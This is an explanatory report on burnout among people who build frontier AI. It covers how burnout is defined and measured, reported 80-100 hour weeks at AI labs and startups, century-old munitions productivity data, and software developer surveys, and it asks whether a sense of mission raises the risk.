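# Burnout among people who build frontier AI, and whether a sense of mission raises the risk

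## What burnout is and how it is measured

Burnout is a syndrome caused by chronic work stress. It involves exhaustion, distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The psychoanalyst Herbert Freudenberger and the social psychologist Christina Maslach independently began studying it in the 1970s. For years researchers looked for it mainly in health care, teaching and social work, where workers are expected to put other people's needs first. They have since studied it in many other kinds of work, including software development.

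The same concern now extends to people who work on advanced AI. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their staff, and people at the bodies that test those models, report very long hours, strain and departures on health grounds. Many of them also believe that their work matters for the future of civilisation. Mission motivation means working hard because one believes that the goal of the organisation or field matters greatly to others. Such a belief could help people bear a hard job, but it could also lead them to work far too long. Few researchers have studied burnout in this workforce directly, so most of the relevant evidence comes from doctors, nurses, police officers and software developers.

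### The definition and the questionnaire

The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" (World Health Organization, 2019, *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*). Its three parts are depleted energy, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and lower professional efficacy. The term covers only work, so a parent's exhaustion from caring for a newborn does not count. ICD-11 classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and lists it in a chapter on reasons for contacting health services that are not themselves illnesses.

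The three parts of burnout come from early qualitative research by Maslach and others. According to *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016), exhaustion includes fatigue and feeling worn out; cynicism includes irritability, withdrawal and loss of idealism; and inefficacy includes low morale, falling productivity and an inability to cope.

The standard instrument is the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI), which Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The version for general occupations, which would suit an AI lab, has 16 statements, and respondents mark how often each applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). In paraphrase, the exhaustion statements concern feeling drained by work or tired at the thought of another day of it. The cynicism statements concern losing interest in the job and doubting that it matters. The efficacy statements are positive and concern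 solving problems well and contributing something of value. Full burnout means high exhaustion, high cynicism and low efficacy. The three scores are not combined into a total.

Rival instruments measure fewer aspects of burnout. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory measures exhaustion and disengagement, and the Copenhagen Burnout Inventory measures only exhaustion. Maslach and Leiter object that if burnout were only exhaustion, the term would be unnecessary, and that a scale for tiredness will miss "a crisis of meaning or values". They also report that people who score high only on exhaustion, the "overextended", experience work very differently from people with the full syndrome, while people who score high only on cynicism have an experience closer to the full syndrome.

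The choice of scale matters when studying whether a sense of mission raises the risk of burnout. Someone who believes that the fate of civilisation depends on her work is unlikely to agree that it is pointless, however tired she is. A strong sense of mission might therefore keep cynicism scores low without reducing exhaustion. If so, a study that required high scores on both would find little burnout among such people, even though a study of exhaustion alone might find a lot.

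### Why prevalence figures vary so widely

Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024), two psychologists who are critical of the concept of burnout, write in *Beliefs about burnout* that nobody knows how common it is. Researchers have never agreed on diagnostic criteria, so each team decides for itself what counts as a case. A review they cite found 142 different definitions in 182 studies of physicians.

The share of people counted as burned out depends heavily on which of three common measures is used. A single yes/no question ("Are you burned out?") counts everyone who thinks the word describes them, including people who have had a bad month. A high exhaustion score identifies people who are very tired, whether or not they have become cynical about their jobs. Far fewer people score high on all three dimensions. Of the 208 doctors in Sudan who answered the questionnaire in *A cross-sectional survey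 of burnout in a sample of resident physicians*, 70.7% had high exhaustion and 13.9% had high burnout on all three dimensions.

A "high" exhaustion score can also reflect fairly infrequent symptoms. On the version of the MBI for human services, exhaustion scores run from 0 to 54, and the Sudanese survey counted 27 or more as high. A doctor who reports each of the nine symptoms a few times a month scores 27.

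Estimates can vary even more depending on how often symptoms must occur to count as burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld point to a national survey of nearly 7,000 surgical residents in which estimates ran from 3% to 91%. The 3% estimate includes only residents with daily symptoms of both exhaustion and detachment from patients, while the 91% estimate includes anyone with either symptom a few times a year. Estimates for whole workforces also vary widely. A 2020 Gallup survey suggested that burnout might affect as many as 76% of American workers, while *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts it at 4–7% of working people.

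Older editions of the MBI manual printed cut-off scores, which made these counts seem authoritative. The cut-offs came from dividing early samples of workers into thirds, so about a third of those workers scored "high" regardless of their health. The MBI's developers later called this a mistake and dropped the cut-offs from the fourth edition.

These problems affect comparisons between groups less than they affect raw percentages, provided that both groups answered the same questions. *When work interferes with life* describes an American study in which 45.8% of physicians had at least one burnout symptom on the full MBI. On a two-item measure, 37.9% of physicians had symptoms, compared with 27.8% of a general population sample. The ten-point gap is more informative than either percentage for physicians alone. A burnout rate for AI staff would need a similar comparison group.

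### Tiredness, workaholism, moral distress and depression

Burnout develops when overload is chronic and leaves little opportunity to recover, whereas ordinary tiredness lifts after a weekend or a holiday. The distinction is easy to blur in practice. Bianchi and Schonfeld, for example, criticise one recent proposal that would classify a person as a clinical case for having symptoms "sometimes".

Workaholism is a pattern of working excessively and compulsively, and burnout is a state that may result from it. An engineer who works seventy hours a week because she enjoys the problem is not a workaholic in this sense, but a colleague who works fifty and cannot stop without feeling guilty may be one, even if he is not yet exhausted.

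Moral distress is strain from taking part in, or failing to stop, something one believes to be wrong. A safety researcher who thinks her employer is releasing a model too early could suffer from it even if she works ordinary hours. It may also be one cause of burnout. Maslach and Leiter list conflict between a worker's values and the organisation's among the causes of burnout, because it forces a trade-off between the work people want to do and the work they have to do.

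Depression is much harder to separate from burnout. Its symptoms include loss of energy, loss of interest, poor concentration and feelings of worthlessness, and a person with burnout may have all of these. Bianchi and Schonfeld see no good grounds for the common belief that burnout is something other than a depressive condition. Burnout is defined as a syndrome, meaning a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, but in dozens of studies exhaustion correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, the other two parts of its definition. They therefore question why the definition includes cynicism and leaves out low mood. They also reject the argument that burnout is distinct because it comes from work while depression can come from anywhere, since back pain is the same condition whether or not a job caused it.

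Maslach and Leiter argue that burnout and depression are linked but distinct, and they attribute much of the apparent overlap to the questionnaires. In one study that reported a correlation of 0.77 (where 1 would be a perfect match), five of the nine items on the depression scale concerned fatigue or something close to it, and the burnout scale measured little besides fatigue. Studies using the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI) found correlations of 0.33 to 0.61 between exhaustion and various depression scales.

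Larger analyses have not settled whether burnout is distinct from depression. *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety* (Koutsimani, Montgomery and Georganta, 2019) pooled 69 studies, found a correlation of 0.52 between burnout and depression, with lower values in the better studies, and concluded that the two are different constructs. *Burnout or Depression?* (Baka, Prusik and Grala, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a random sample of 9,793 Polish police officers, in whom exhaustion and disengagement were closely related to depression but statistically separable from it. It also reports the strongest figure against that conclusion, a correlation of 0.80 between exhaustion and depression across 14 samples, from an analysis led by Bianchi.

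A correlation of 0.52 means that two scores share about a quarter of their variation, and 0.80 means nearly two thirds. Neither figure is enough to show whether burnout and depression are one condition or two, because even the parts of a single syndrome do not correlate perfectly. It would help to compare how strongly burnout's components correlate with each other and with depression, but Bianchi and Schonfeld note that the large meta-analyses did not do this. Both sides also have a stake in the debate, because Maslach co-wrote the MBI, and Bianchi and Schonfeld devised the rival Occupational Depression Inventory.

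When someone reports burnout, the American Medical Association stresses the need to rule out adjustment, anxiety and mood disorders. An engineer who says she is burned out may need treatment for depression, not just two weeks of leave.

### Job demands and job resources

The most widely used account of how work produces burnout is the job demands-resources model. Demands are the features of work that require effort, such as hours, deadlines and conflict. Resources are the features that help people meet demands or recover from them, such as control, support and clear goals. *From Gains to Strains* (Feng, Afroz and Sarma, 2026) used the model to study 442 software developers whose workplaces were adopting generative AI. It measured demands with items such as having more work than one can do well, and resources with items such as how much influence developers have over how they do their tasks.

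The model has two main paths. In the first, demands drain energy, and people become exhausted when the drain lasts longer than they can recover from. In the second, resources sustain motivation, and people who lack them tend to withdraw from the job. Resources also soften the effect of demands, so the same deadline is less draining for someone who has help and some say over the schedule.

Lena, an invented engineer, is six weeks from a model release. The date is fixed, a training run has failed twice, and a colleague who knew the evaluation code has just left. Lena works harder to compensate. She monitors the run from home in the evenings, so she gets little psychological detachment, which means mentally switching off from work outside working hours. She sleeps badly and starts the next day with less energy, and the same task now tires her more. By the fifth week she is exhausted and making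 mistakes, and fixing them adds to her workload.

Lena would cope better with more resources, such as a manager who drops a feature from the release, two colleagues who share the night watch, and the freedom to decide which tests to run first. The weeks would still be hard, but each problem would drain her less and she could see her work having an effect. If she loses these resources, she may begin to protect herself by caring less and treating the last round of tests as a formality, which would be the start of cynicism. Much also depends on whether she has time to recover after the release. Two quiet weeks might be enough, but she would not recover if another release cycle started on Monday.

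In this model, a sense of mission could act as a resource, because it gives people a reason to carry on. It could also raise the demands that Lena accepts, if she refuses the offer to share the night watch because the run seems too important to leave to anyone else. The model does not determine which effect is larger.

The model is also unlikely to explain most burnout. Bianchi and Schonfeld review two large syntheses of studies that followed the same workers over time. In one, covering 48 studies and 26,319 people, job stressors had only small effects on later burnout, and even those were probably overestimates. In the other, covering 29 studies and 14,486 people, demands and resources explained little of the variation. Both found that the reverse effect, in which burned-out people went on to report more demands, was larger or better supported. Trouble outside work, personality, sleep disorders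 and thyroid disease may all contribute to burnout. These averages come from ordinary jobs, so extreme hours could have a greater effect than they suggest, but they are still a reason not to attribute every case of burnout at a frontier lab to its schedule.

### The people concerned, and the question

Four groups of workers matter here, and their demands and resources probably differ.

- **Capabilities staff** are the researchers and engineers who make models more capable. They are well paid and have large computing budgets, and they work to release dates and against competitors.
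- **Safety staff inside labs** do research, testing and monitoring meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They share the release calendar and may lack the authority to delay a launch that worries them, which exposes them more to moral distress.
- **Government evaluators**, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state. They often depend on companies for access and may have little time before a release.
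- **Researchers at non-profits or on short grants** work on similar problems from outside. Many have more freedom over what they study and less security, and some work largely alone.

People move between these groups, and people in any of them can have a strong sense of mission. A sense of mission overlaps with what psychologists call a calling, which is the experience of one's work as a purpose or duty. It also overlaps with passion for the work, which a person may control or feel driven by.

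The central question is whether people with a stronger sense of mission burn out more often, less often or as often as others who work the same hours under the same conditions. Simply comparing the two groups would reveal little about this, because the first group may also work longer hours, choose harder jobs or get more support from like-minded colleagues. A fair test would measure sense of mission first, match people on hours, control over their work, support and pay, and then follow them over time, including those who quit. It would report exhaustion and cynicism separately. It would also need a companion study that doesn't match on hours, because longer hours may be one of the main ways a sense of mission leads to burnout.

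## Working hours and pressure at frontier AI labs

Much of the public evidence on how long staff at frontier labs work comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal published interviews with AI researchers and executives in October 2025, and the BBC published interviews with current and former staff in August 2026.

### The reported hours

*AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), written for the Journal, reports that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. A 100-hour week means working more than 14 hours a day with no day off, which leaves someone who sleeps seven hours a night 19 hours a week for meals, travel and other people.

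The two reporters name three interviewees in the article, which JL (2025) reposted as *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*. They are Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Aparna Chennapragada, who runs AI products at Microsoft. None of the three says how many hours they work. The other workers are anonymous, and the reporters do not say how many they interviewed. They write that the heaviest schedules fell on a fairly small group, many of whom were improving core models or turning new capabilities into products. These teams often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home, so 80 to 100 hours is probably not the typical week at a lab.

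A former technical employee of OpenAI told the BBC that they worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, according to TechSpot's summary of the interviews. In the same summary, other employees said that major development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* gives a slightly weaker account, in which sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period. The difference matters because one 90-hour week followed by a rest is much less of a strain than four in a row.

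*If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working* (Dellinger, 2026), a third summary, has a more serious discrepancy: it gives 50 to 60 hours as the standard week at OpenAI, while TechSpot and Asia Business Daily both attribute those hours to the startup where the former OpenAI employee now works. Their version fits better with the 70 hours or more a week that the same person worked at OpenAI.

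TechSpot's summary describes four individual workers: the one from OpenAI, a current and a former employee of Meta, and Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026. The 90-hour figure came from an unstated number of others. Neither the Journal's reporters nor the summaries of the BBC interviews give an average for any company. Reporters writing about long hours also tend to look for people who work them, and people describing a usual week from memory may well recall a bad one. The OpenAI figure comes from someone who left in 2025, so it is older than its publication date suggests.

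Spending records, which do not depend on anyone's memory, suggest that more people in the San Francisco area were working on Saturdays in 2025. Ramp, which manages business expenses, recorded a surge that year in takeout and delivery orders charged to corporate cards in the area between noon and midnight on Saturdays. Olson and Bobrowsky report that the rise was far larger than in earlier years or in other American cities. But the data cover all of Ramp's customers in the area, including small startups, and the figure would also rise if a firm began paying for Saturday meals for staff who had always come in. The data would also miss anyone who ate in a company canteen, and some AI companies now serve food at weekends.

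Most of the people in these accounts build models or products, and none of the accounts covers government evaluators or researchers on short grants. Batson comes closest to safety work, since he describes his aim as understanding the models faster than they change.

### "996" and the startups

Much of the public discussion of overwork in AI concerns the 996 schedule, which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, for a total of 72 hours a week. Chinese technology companies made it famous. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) notes that China ruled mandatory 72-hour weeks illegal in 2021, after several workers' deaths. American federal law sets no limit on weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over.

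The clearest cases are startups. Nolan (2025) reported on Silicon Valley AI firms that expected staff to work 996, a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, that is outlawed in China. Orosz (2025) collected further examples. Cognition, which makes an AI coding tool, expects 80 hours or more a week, and its chief executive wrote that many staff live where they work. Lovable, another coding company, advertised for people who thrive on long hours "with AGI timelines approaching". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The founder of Icon, an advertising startup, asked why anyone would work six days when they could work seven.

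Most of these firms build products and do not train the most capable models, so their rules are weak evidence about frontier labs. Orosz's list includes two closer cases. An engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that his team was "grinding in the office day and night", and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in its AI unit that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot of productivity". Sixty hours is well short of 996, but the Journal's interviewees said that their most intense periods exceeded 996. One startup executive joked about "0-0-2", meaning midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at weekends.

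Axios distinguishes 996 as a regular schedule from a burst of work before a deadline. The difference is whether people get time to recover. Sewak told the Journal that at her level "there doesn't seem to be any kind of natural stopping point", and that no one was taking a holiday. If that is accurate, the lack of breaks between sprints may matter as much as the hours worked in any one week.

### What generates the hours

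Each new model from a rival lab raises the standard that the next one has to meet, and Dellinger attributes part of the overwork to this competition. A lead can shrink quickly. Orosz gives the example of Magic.dev, a startup that claimed in 2024 to have a model that could take in 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, about a thousand times what most models could handle. A year later, Google's and Anthropic's models could take in two million and one million, which cut the lead to between fifty- and a hundredfold, and Magic.dev had still not released its model to the public. A company in that position can see its lead shrink with every month of delay. Many founders also believe that the first company to reach AGI will dominate the industry, which makes delay seem even more damaging.

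Competition explains why a lab wants to move fast, but not why the work falls on so few people. The best source on that is *Burning out*, an essay in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build the open Olmo language models. Lambert writes that around the launch of ChatGPT, in late 2022, post-training (shaping a model's behaviour after its initial training) had two or perhaps three stages, and one or two people could manage a process. Now, he says, teams produce many checkpoints (saved versions of a model), then merge them, cut them up and put them in sequence. They have to combine many streams of work on data and algorithms into a few finished models a year.

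As a result, Lambert's own job changed from ordinary researcher to something like a technical lead, who tries to predict what will block the project and moves to wherever the risk is greatest. A lead has to hold a lot of technical detail in their head, which Lambert says pushes out hobbies and peace of mind. The role is also hard to hand over, because a lead who has followed forty checkpoints for two months would need days to brief a replacement, and nobody has that time in the last weeks before a release. Hiring more people might therefore do little to shorten the lead's week, at least at first.

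Limited computing time adds to the pressure. Lambert sees as many easy improvements as he did a year earlier, but each now takes more effort or more processors. Larger training runs also produce more kinds of error. When processors are scarce, a run that fails at midnight and sits idle until morning wastes computing time that other teams are waiting for, which gives people a reason to keep checking. Scarcity can also affect engineers who don't work on training. Shali told the BBC that Google had moved processors and memory to AI projects, that internal systems elsewhere failed more often, and that engineers worked through the night to fix them. He says his sleep and health have improved since he left.

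A new model's behaviour is also hard to predict, which makes the work hard to schedule. Batson told Olson and Bobrowsky that researchers often do not know what a training run will produce until it ends, or what the model will do until they test it. Some companies appoint "captains", who watch a model's outputs closely for a short rotation or oversee a product for several weeks. Knowing that someone is watching can protect the rest of the team, but the benefit depends on whether they actually disengage from work.

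Managers also add pressure. The former OpenAI employee described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. At Meta, workers spoke of being "drafted" onto AI teams. One former employee told the BBC that people could not refuse without quitting, and that the projects had no clear end. Meta had cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, sparing its newest model-building team. In a memo explaining the cuts, quoted in PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that with a smaller team "each person will be more load-bearing". He meant it as a benefit, and some staff may have welcomed the wider scope. In terms of job demands and resources, though, the change certainly raises demands but adds control only if managers grant it.

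Money may also contribute to the long hours, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Orosz thinks that few people would work more than 80 hours a week indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays, but that most would do it for one to three years to leave with $10 million. Google hired 40 people from the coding startup Windsurf ten months after it launched its main product, and Orosz reckons that some of the engineers may have made that much. Founders stand to make several times more, so they have reason to push their staff. However, some of the people in the Journal's article were already millionaires many times over and said that they had not had time to spend the money. Shares that they would lose by leaving might keep them in the job, but would not by themselves explain why they work on Saturday nights.

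### Whether people choose these hours

Many of the Journal's interviewees said that the work had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. They also said repeatedly that they worked long hours by choice. If they are right, outsiders may seem to have little to worry about, because these are well-paid adults with other job offers.

Some of them plainly enjoy the work. Batson called his subject "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now", and Sewak spoke of not wanting to leave good ideas unexplored. Lambert observes that core OpenAI staff seem to love the work even on the most extreme schedules. He compares training a language model with elite sport, which he knows from rowing for Cornell University. In both, the goal is distant and the margins are small. Much of the effort goes into small tasks that nobody wants to do at the time, and a team only learns how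 good its methods are when it meets its rivals, a few times a year. He writes that training for 20 hours a week on top of a degree could feel easy because he loved it.

Twenty hours of rowing, even with a student's coursework added, is far less than 80 hours at a desk, and a rowing season ends. Lambert concludes that AI researchers should value rest as athletes do. Several top researchers told the Journal that their situation was like war, an analogy Lambert calls out of touch. Batson likened the situation to his time in a Covid-19 testing laboratory. People can endure a great deal in an emergency because they expect it to end, but Lambert doubts that this one will end soon. He calls AI progress "a long-haul" and does not expect everyone to reach AGI and go home.

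People can also enjoy their work and still be exhausted by it. Lambert cares about his work, but he writes that as he gets deeper into "the hole of burnout", his writing gets worse and he becomes slower to spot technical dead ends. A study of AI tools in ordinary office work suggests one reason people may underrate the strain. A researcher told Counts, a writer at UC Berkeley's business school, that workers talked about momentum and new abilities while they were using the tools, but when they looked back over their work more broadly, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. An engineer could likewise feel good about her work many times a day during a month that was wearing her out overall.

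Lambert reads the phrase "by choice" differently from the people who used it. He argues that the best researchers feel they must do the work or fall behind, and that there is always one more experiment to run or paper to read. He thinks newcomers are running out of time to join the leading group. A doctoral student who replied to his essay on a Saturday night, after a day of study, wrote "Nobody is forcing me" but said the only alternative was to miss every interesting project in the field. The student also called it a huge privilege to be part of the moment.

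People who work long hours because they fear falling behind choose those hours in a limited sense. Each may prefer working 90 hours a week to losing ground, but all of them would prefer 55 if their competitors also stopped at 55, which no one can arrange alone. A worker's consent to the hours is therefore poor evidence that they suit her.

Hiring can also select for people who accept long hours. KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley* reports that some employers require 996 and that some use it to filter applicants. Orosz expects AI startups to do more to screen out people who resist very long weeks, and he notes that such hours already exclude many with family duties or long commutes. Most of the staff who remain will truthfully say that they chose the schedule, but we can learn little from them about how other people would cope with it. Employees can also feel pressure without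 a written rule. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once publicised his own 90-hour weeks, and a junior engineer could infer from this that long hours were expected.

A sense of mission is hard to separate from these other motives. Batson told the Journal that Anthropic's stated concern for ethical AI fuels his work ethic, but he also spoke of scientific curiosity. Lambert says that his only reason to continue is to help make AI "a wonderful technology for the world". Others, he says, are on a path to lasting wealth, and he expects the many who have neither motive to reach their limit sooner. If he is right, a sense of mission would be protective, at least for a while. But this is one insider's impression, and people who can work longer before they stop may also be in a worse state when they do.

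One way to separate these motives is to follow people when a single pressure changes. The former OpenAI employee went from working at least 70 hours in most weeks to 50 or 60, apart from sprints, after changing employers but staying in AI. That suggests the old employer accounted for some of the hours, although a person who was already tired may have looked for an easier job. A study could track hundreds of people who change managers or teams, or whose company drops a harsh review system. If hours fall when reviews soften, managerial pressure was part of the cause.

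Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and a similar test will be possible once its staff can sell theirs. People working mainly for money should then work less or leave, while those who love the problem or believe in the mission should carry on much as before. Fear of falling behind is harder to isolate, because it eases only when competitors slow down too. Researchers could at least ask people how many hours a week they would work if everyone else in their field worked 50. They could also ask how people feel on days off, which would help distinguish enjoyment from workaholism.

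### Company replies and Anthropic's delay

The companies have said little publicly about these conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Google and Meta declined to comment. According to TechSpot, Meta has reportedly softened its approach to reassigning staff, though it had already moved many of them. OpenAI has encouraged other employers to try a four-day week without cutting pay, but its former employee said the company never tried one while they were there. At Microsoft, Chennapragada has told staff to let AI do the round-the-clock work, telling them "That 24/7 is not you". The shortest working week that any worker reports in these accounts is 50 to 60 hours, at the former OpenAI employee's new startup.

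Anthropic took the most concrete step towards a slower pace. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei did not indicate that staff workloads played a part in the decision, and Lotz does not report any change in hours.

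The delay could ease the pressure on staff or add to it. Engineers who were preparing the training run may get some slack, but colleagues now expect results from the security and alignment teams within six weeks, so the delay may feel like a deadline to them. The labs are also still competing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so some staff may feel they have to catch up in January. A slowdown across all the labs would relieve more of that pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to govern the pace of the whole frontier. If governments adopted something like it, researchers could see which staff still worked on Saturdays when no other lab was getting ahead.

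## Burnout in software development and other intense technical work

Some jobs in which researchers have studied long hours and burnout resemble work at a frontier lab. Software developers write and debug code against release dates, and doctoral students spend years on research that may not work out. Making artillery shells has much less in common with AI research, but its output is easy to measure because shells can be counted.

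### Long hours and health

The largest estimates of the harm from long hours concern heart disease and stroke, not burnout. Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of working hours from 154 countries with two reviews of research on hours and health in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke*, a joint project of the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. Compared with people who worked 35 to 40 hours a week, those who worked 55 or more had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply. The team attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to working 55 or more hours a week.

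The evidence was much weaker below 55 hours. People who worked 41 to 48 hours had no clear increase in either disease, and there was only limited evidence of a rise in strokes among those who worked 49 to 54. The top category has no upper limit, so it groups people who work 56 hours with people who work 95. If the risk keeps rising with hours, the averages understate it for people who work the longest hours.

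To estimate the number of deaths from a relative risk, the team also needed to know how many people work such hours. In its simplest form, the calculation attributes a fraction p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) of all cases to the exposure, where p is the exposed share of the population and RR is the relative risk. If a tenth of people worked 55 hours or more a week, long hours would account for 0.035/1.035, or about 3.4%, of strokes. The absolute risk for a young engineer is small. If two in 10,000 people her age had a stroke each year, a 35% increase would raise that to 2.7 in 10,000.

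In a newer estimate, the ILO attributes more than 840,000 deaths a year to five hazards, according to UN News' *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early* (2026). The hazards are long hours, job strain, effort that outweighs its rewards, job insecurity, and bullying and harassment. The higher total therefore does not mean that long hours have become deadlier since 2016.

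Depression is closer to burnout than stroke is, but it is less consistently linked to long hours. The meta-analysis *Long working hours and depressive symptoms* linked long hours to 50% higher odds of later depressive symptoms in Asian countries and 11% higher odds in European ones. It found no association in North America, where many frontier lab staff work. The odds ratio there was 0.97 (1 means no difference), but the confidence interval was 0.70 to 1.34, so the odds could still be up to a third higher.

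Definitions of long hours also vary between studies, with some starting at 40 or 45 a week. Some studies include part-time workers in the comparison group, but people in poor health may choose part-time jobs, which would make long hours look safer than they are. *Overtime Work as a Predictor of Major Depressive Episode*, a five-year follow-up of British civil servants, did link overtime to later depression. The link stayed about the same or grew stronger after adjusting for physical illness, alcohol use, job strain and support at work, so these factors do not seem to explain it.

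### What munitions workers produced

Employers who ask for very long weeks presumably expect more work from them, and some of the best evidence on whether they get it is a century old. When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended limits on hours in munitions factories. Men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week and a few worked more than 100, similar to the longest weeks that frontier lab staff report. A government committee investigated how hours affected output, and Pencavel (2014) reanalysed its figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

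His main data are 122 weekly records from four groups of workers in one large factory, including about 100 women who shaped fuze bodies and 56 men who did heavier work. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the wage sheets recorded what they produced. The workers did not know that anyone would study them.

The factory's output rose in proportion to hours worked, up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Output at 70 hours was about the same as at 56.

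A simple formula gives a curve with those features. If a normal hour of output is what a worker produced in an hour during a week of 49 hours or less, then x hours beyond 49 add x − x²/28 normal hours of output. The first seven extra hours add 5.25, and the next seven add only 1.75. A 63-hour week therefore yields 56 normal hours of output and a 70-hour week about 54. Pencavel is cautious about the fall after the peak because few of the recorded weeks were longer than 63 hours. He is more confident that output barely changed with extra time above 60 hours.

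Weeks that included Sunday work also produced about 10% less than weeks with the same total hours but no Sunday work. Pencavel estimates that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days (48 hours) than in seven ten-hour days (70 hours). In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) argues that a long week can also reduce output the following week, because it tires people more and leaves them less time to recover.

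The exact thresholds probably do not apply to AI research. Returns might start to diminish later than 49 hours, because a researcher's week includes reading, meetings and waiting for training runs, and involves little physical effort. They might also start to diminish earlier, because the work takes close concentration. Pencavel expects the threshold to vary with the worker and the task. His longest recorded week averaged 72.5 hours, so the data cannot show what happens at 90.

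Research output is also harder to count. A wage sheet shows when a tired machinist makes fewer fuze bodies, but a tired researcher's hours and lines of code can look excellent even after she misreads an evaluation and sends colleagues in the wrong direction for a week. Lambert described a similar loss when he said burnout made him slower to spot technical dead ends. A lab might accept lower output per hour if the extra hours still brought a release forward, but those hours no longer help once mistakes cancel the gain.

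The munitions workers also had an unusually strong shared purpose, since the country was at war and the army was short of shells. Pencavel suspects that workers in a national emergency may suppress fatigue that would show in peacetime. The output figures also left out workers who were off sick, which would hide some of the effect of long hours. Even so, total output stopped rising at about 63 hours, which suggests that a shared cause did not remove the limit. Nobody measured how much individual workers cared about the war, so we can't tell from the data whether the more committed ones lasted longer.

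### What predicts burnout in software teams

Software developers are a closer match for AI engineers, and two large surveys have tested which of developers' working conditions go with burnout. In the first, *A Model for Understanding and Reducing Developer Burnout* (2023), Trinkenreich, Stol and colleagues surveyed software teams at Globant, a technology services company of about 25,000 people. They analysed 3,281 complete questionnaires, mostly from Latin America and India, after discarding 7,285 that contained blanks.

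The study used structural equation modelling, which estimates a chain of relationships at once and gives each link a number. A link of 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the first measure tends to be half a standard deviation higher on the second. The chain began with culture. Staff who said that people could share bad news without fear, and that the company treated failures as lessons, also reported more belonging (0.48), more encouragement to learn (0.54) and more inclusive teams (0.45). These three were associated with greater satisfaction at work (0.24, 0.22 and 0.12 respectively), and satisfaction was associated with less burnout (−0.29).

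Belonging has only a small indirect effect on burnout. Multiplying the links (0.24 × 0.29) implies that a person one standard deviation higher in belonging would score about 0.07 of a standard deviation lower on burnout. *Guidelines for Cultivating a Sense of Belonging to Reduce Developer Burnout* (Trinkenreich, 2026) treats belonging as a way to reduce burnout. Belonging may be worth having for other reasons, but the Globant model gives little reason to expect that it would reduce burnout much.

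The burnout measure was also weak. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers used two statements, one about whether the team had a manageable workload and sustainable stress, and one about whether people had enough time for their tasks and could focus on one thing at a time. Neither was about whether respondents themselves were exhausted or cynical, so the result mainly shows that satisfied people describe their team's workload as manageable.

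The second survey measured burnout better, using questions adapted from the Maslach Burnout Inventory. In *Predicting Attrition among Software Professionals*, Trinkenreich, Santos and Stol (2024) analysed 13,343 complete responses from a company they call SoftTech. Their description of it closely matches Globant, so the two surveys may cover much of the same workforce. This time the model linked working conditions directly to burnout, and the effects were larger. An open culture had the strongest link to lower burnout (−0.33), followed by opportunities to learn (−0.27) and support from leaders (about −0.15). The model accounted for 45% of the variation in burnout, which is a lot for a survey of this kind.

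SoftTech's human resources department ran the survey, team leaders urged people to complete it, and answers were not anonymous, so some staff probably understated how tired they were.

Ninety days later, the department told the researchers which people had resigned, a total of 474 (3.6%). Burnout and engagement (vigour, dedication and absorption in one's work) were linked about equally strongly to the intention to stay (−0.30 and 0.33). Engagement predicted who actually left better than burnout did, and opportunities to learn were the other leading predictor. Leavers were hard to predict because there were so few of them, and a program that guessed that everyone would stay would be right 96.4% of the time. The researchers therefore scored their models on how well they identified the leavers without raising false alarms.

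Burnout and engagement are separate measures, so a person can be exhausted and still absorbed in the work. If engagement matters more than burnout in decisions to leave, such people may stay in their jobs while their health gets worse, and a company that tracked only its resignation rate would miss them.

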